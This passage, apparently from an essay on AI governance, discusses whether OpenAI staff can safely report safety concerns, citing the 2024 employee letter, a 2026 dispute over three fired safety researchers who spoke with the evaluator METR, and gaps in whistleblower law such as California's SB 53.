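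There is some evidence that OpenAI's staff do report upward, though the best-known cases didn't go through a hotline. Murati and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were among those who complained about Altman's management before the directors fired him. In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman in person that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo says that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. A reporting channel could not have solved this problem, because Kokotajlo had already told the person in charge.

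In June 2024 a group including nine current and former OpenAI employees published a letter asking AI companies for anonymous reporting and an end to agreements that stop people from criticising them. Several current employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. People who trusted the internal channels would have had less reason to do this. The companies could give better evidence of whether these channels work by publishing how many safety reports they receive each year and how many changed a decision. A count of zero might mean nothing was wrong or nobody dared to report it, but a few reports each year that led to changes would be reassuring.

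OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, which became public in October 2026, will make such trust harder to build. Korbak wrote that the reason given was how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident, and that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

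Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described what the researchers did. Companies do need to protect secrets, and a safety researcher could break a reasonable rule. But the remaining staff can't see the evidence either. Cautious staff who don't know which act broke the rules will avoid anything that might, and they may tell evaluators less than they are allowed to.

The law only partly protects employees who raise concerns. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who advised the 2024 group, noted that traditional whistleblower rules typically cover reports of illegal activity, while much of what worries AI researchers is legal. California's SB 53 goes further, protecting certain safety staff who warn officials or responsible people inside the company of a catastrophic danger. It doesn't clearly protect an employee who gives the same warning to an outside evaluator such as METR.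 Companies that invite evaluators should therefore write down what staff may tell evaluators, and agree that nobody will lose their job for answering an evaluator's question in good faith.
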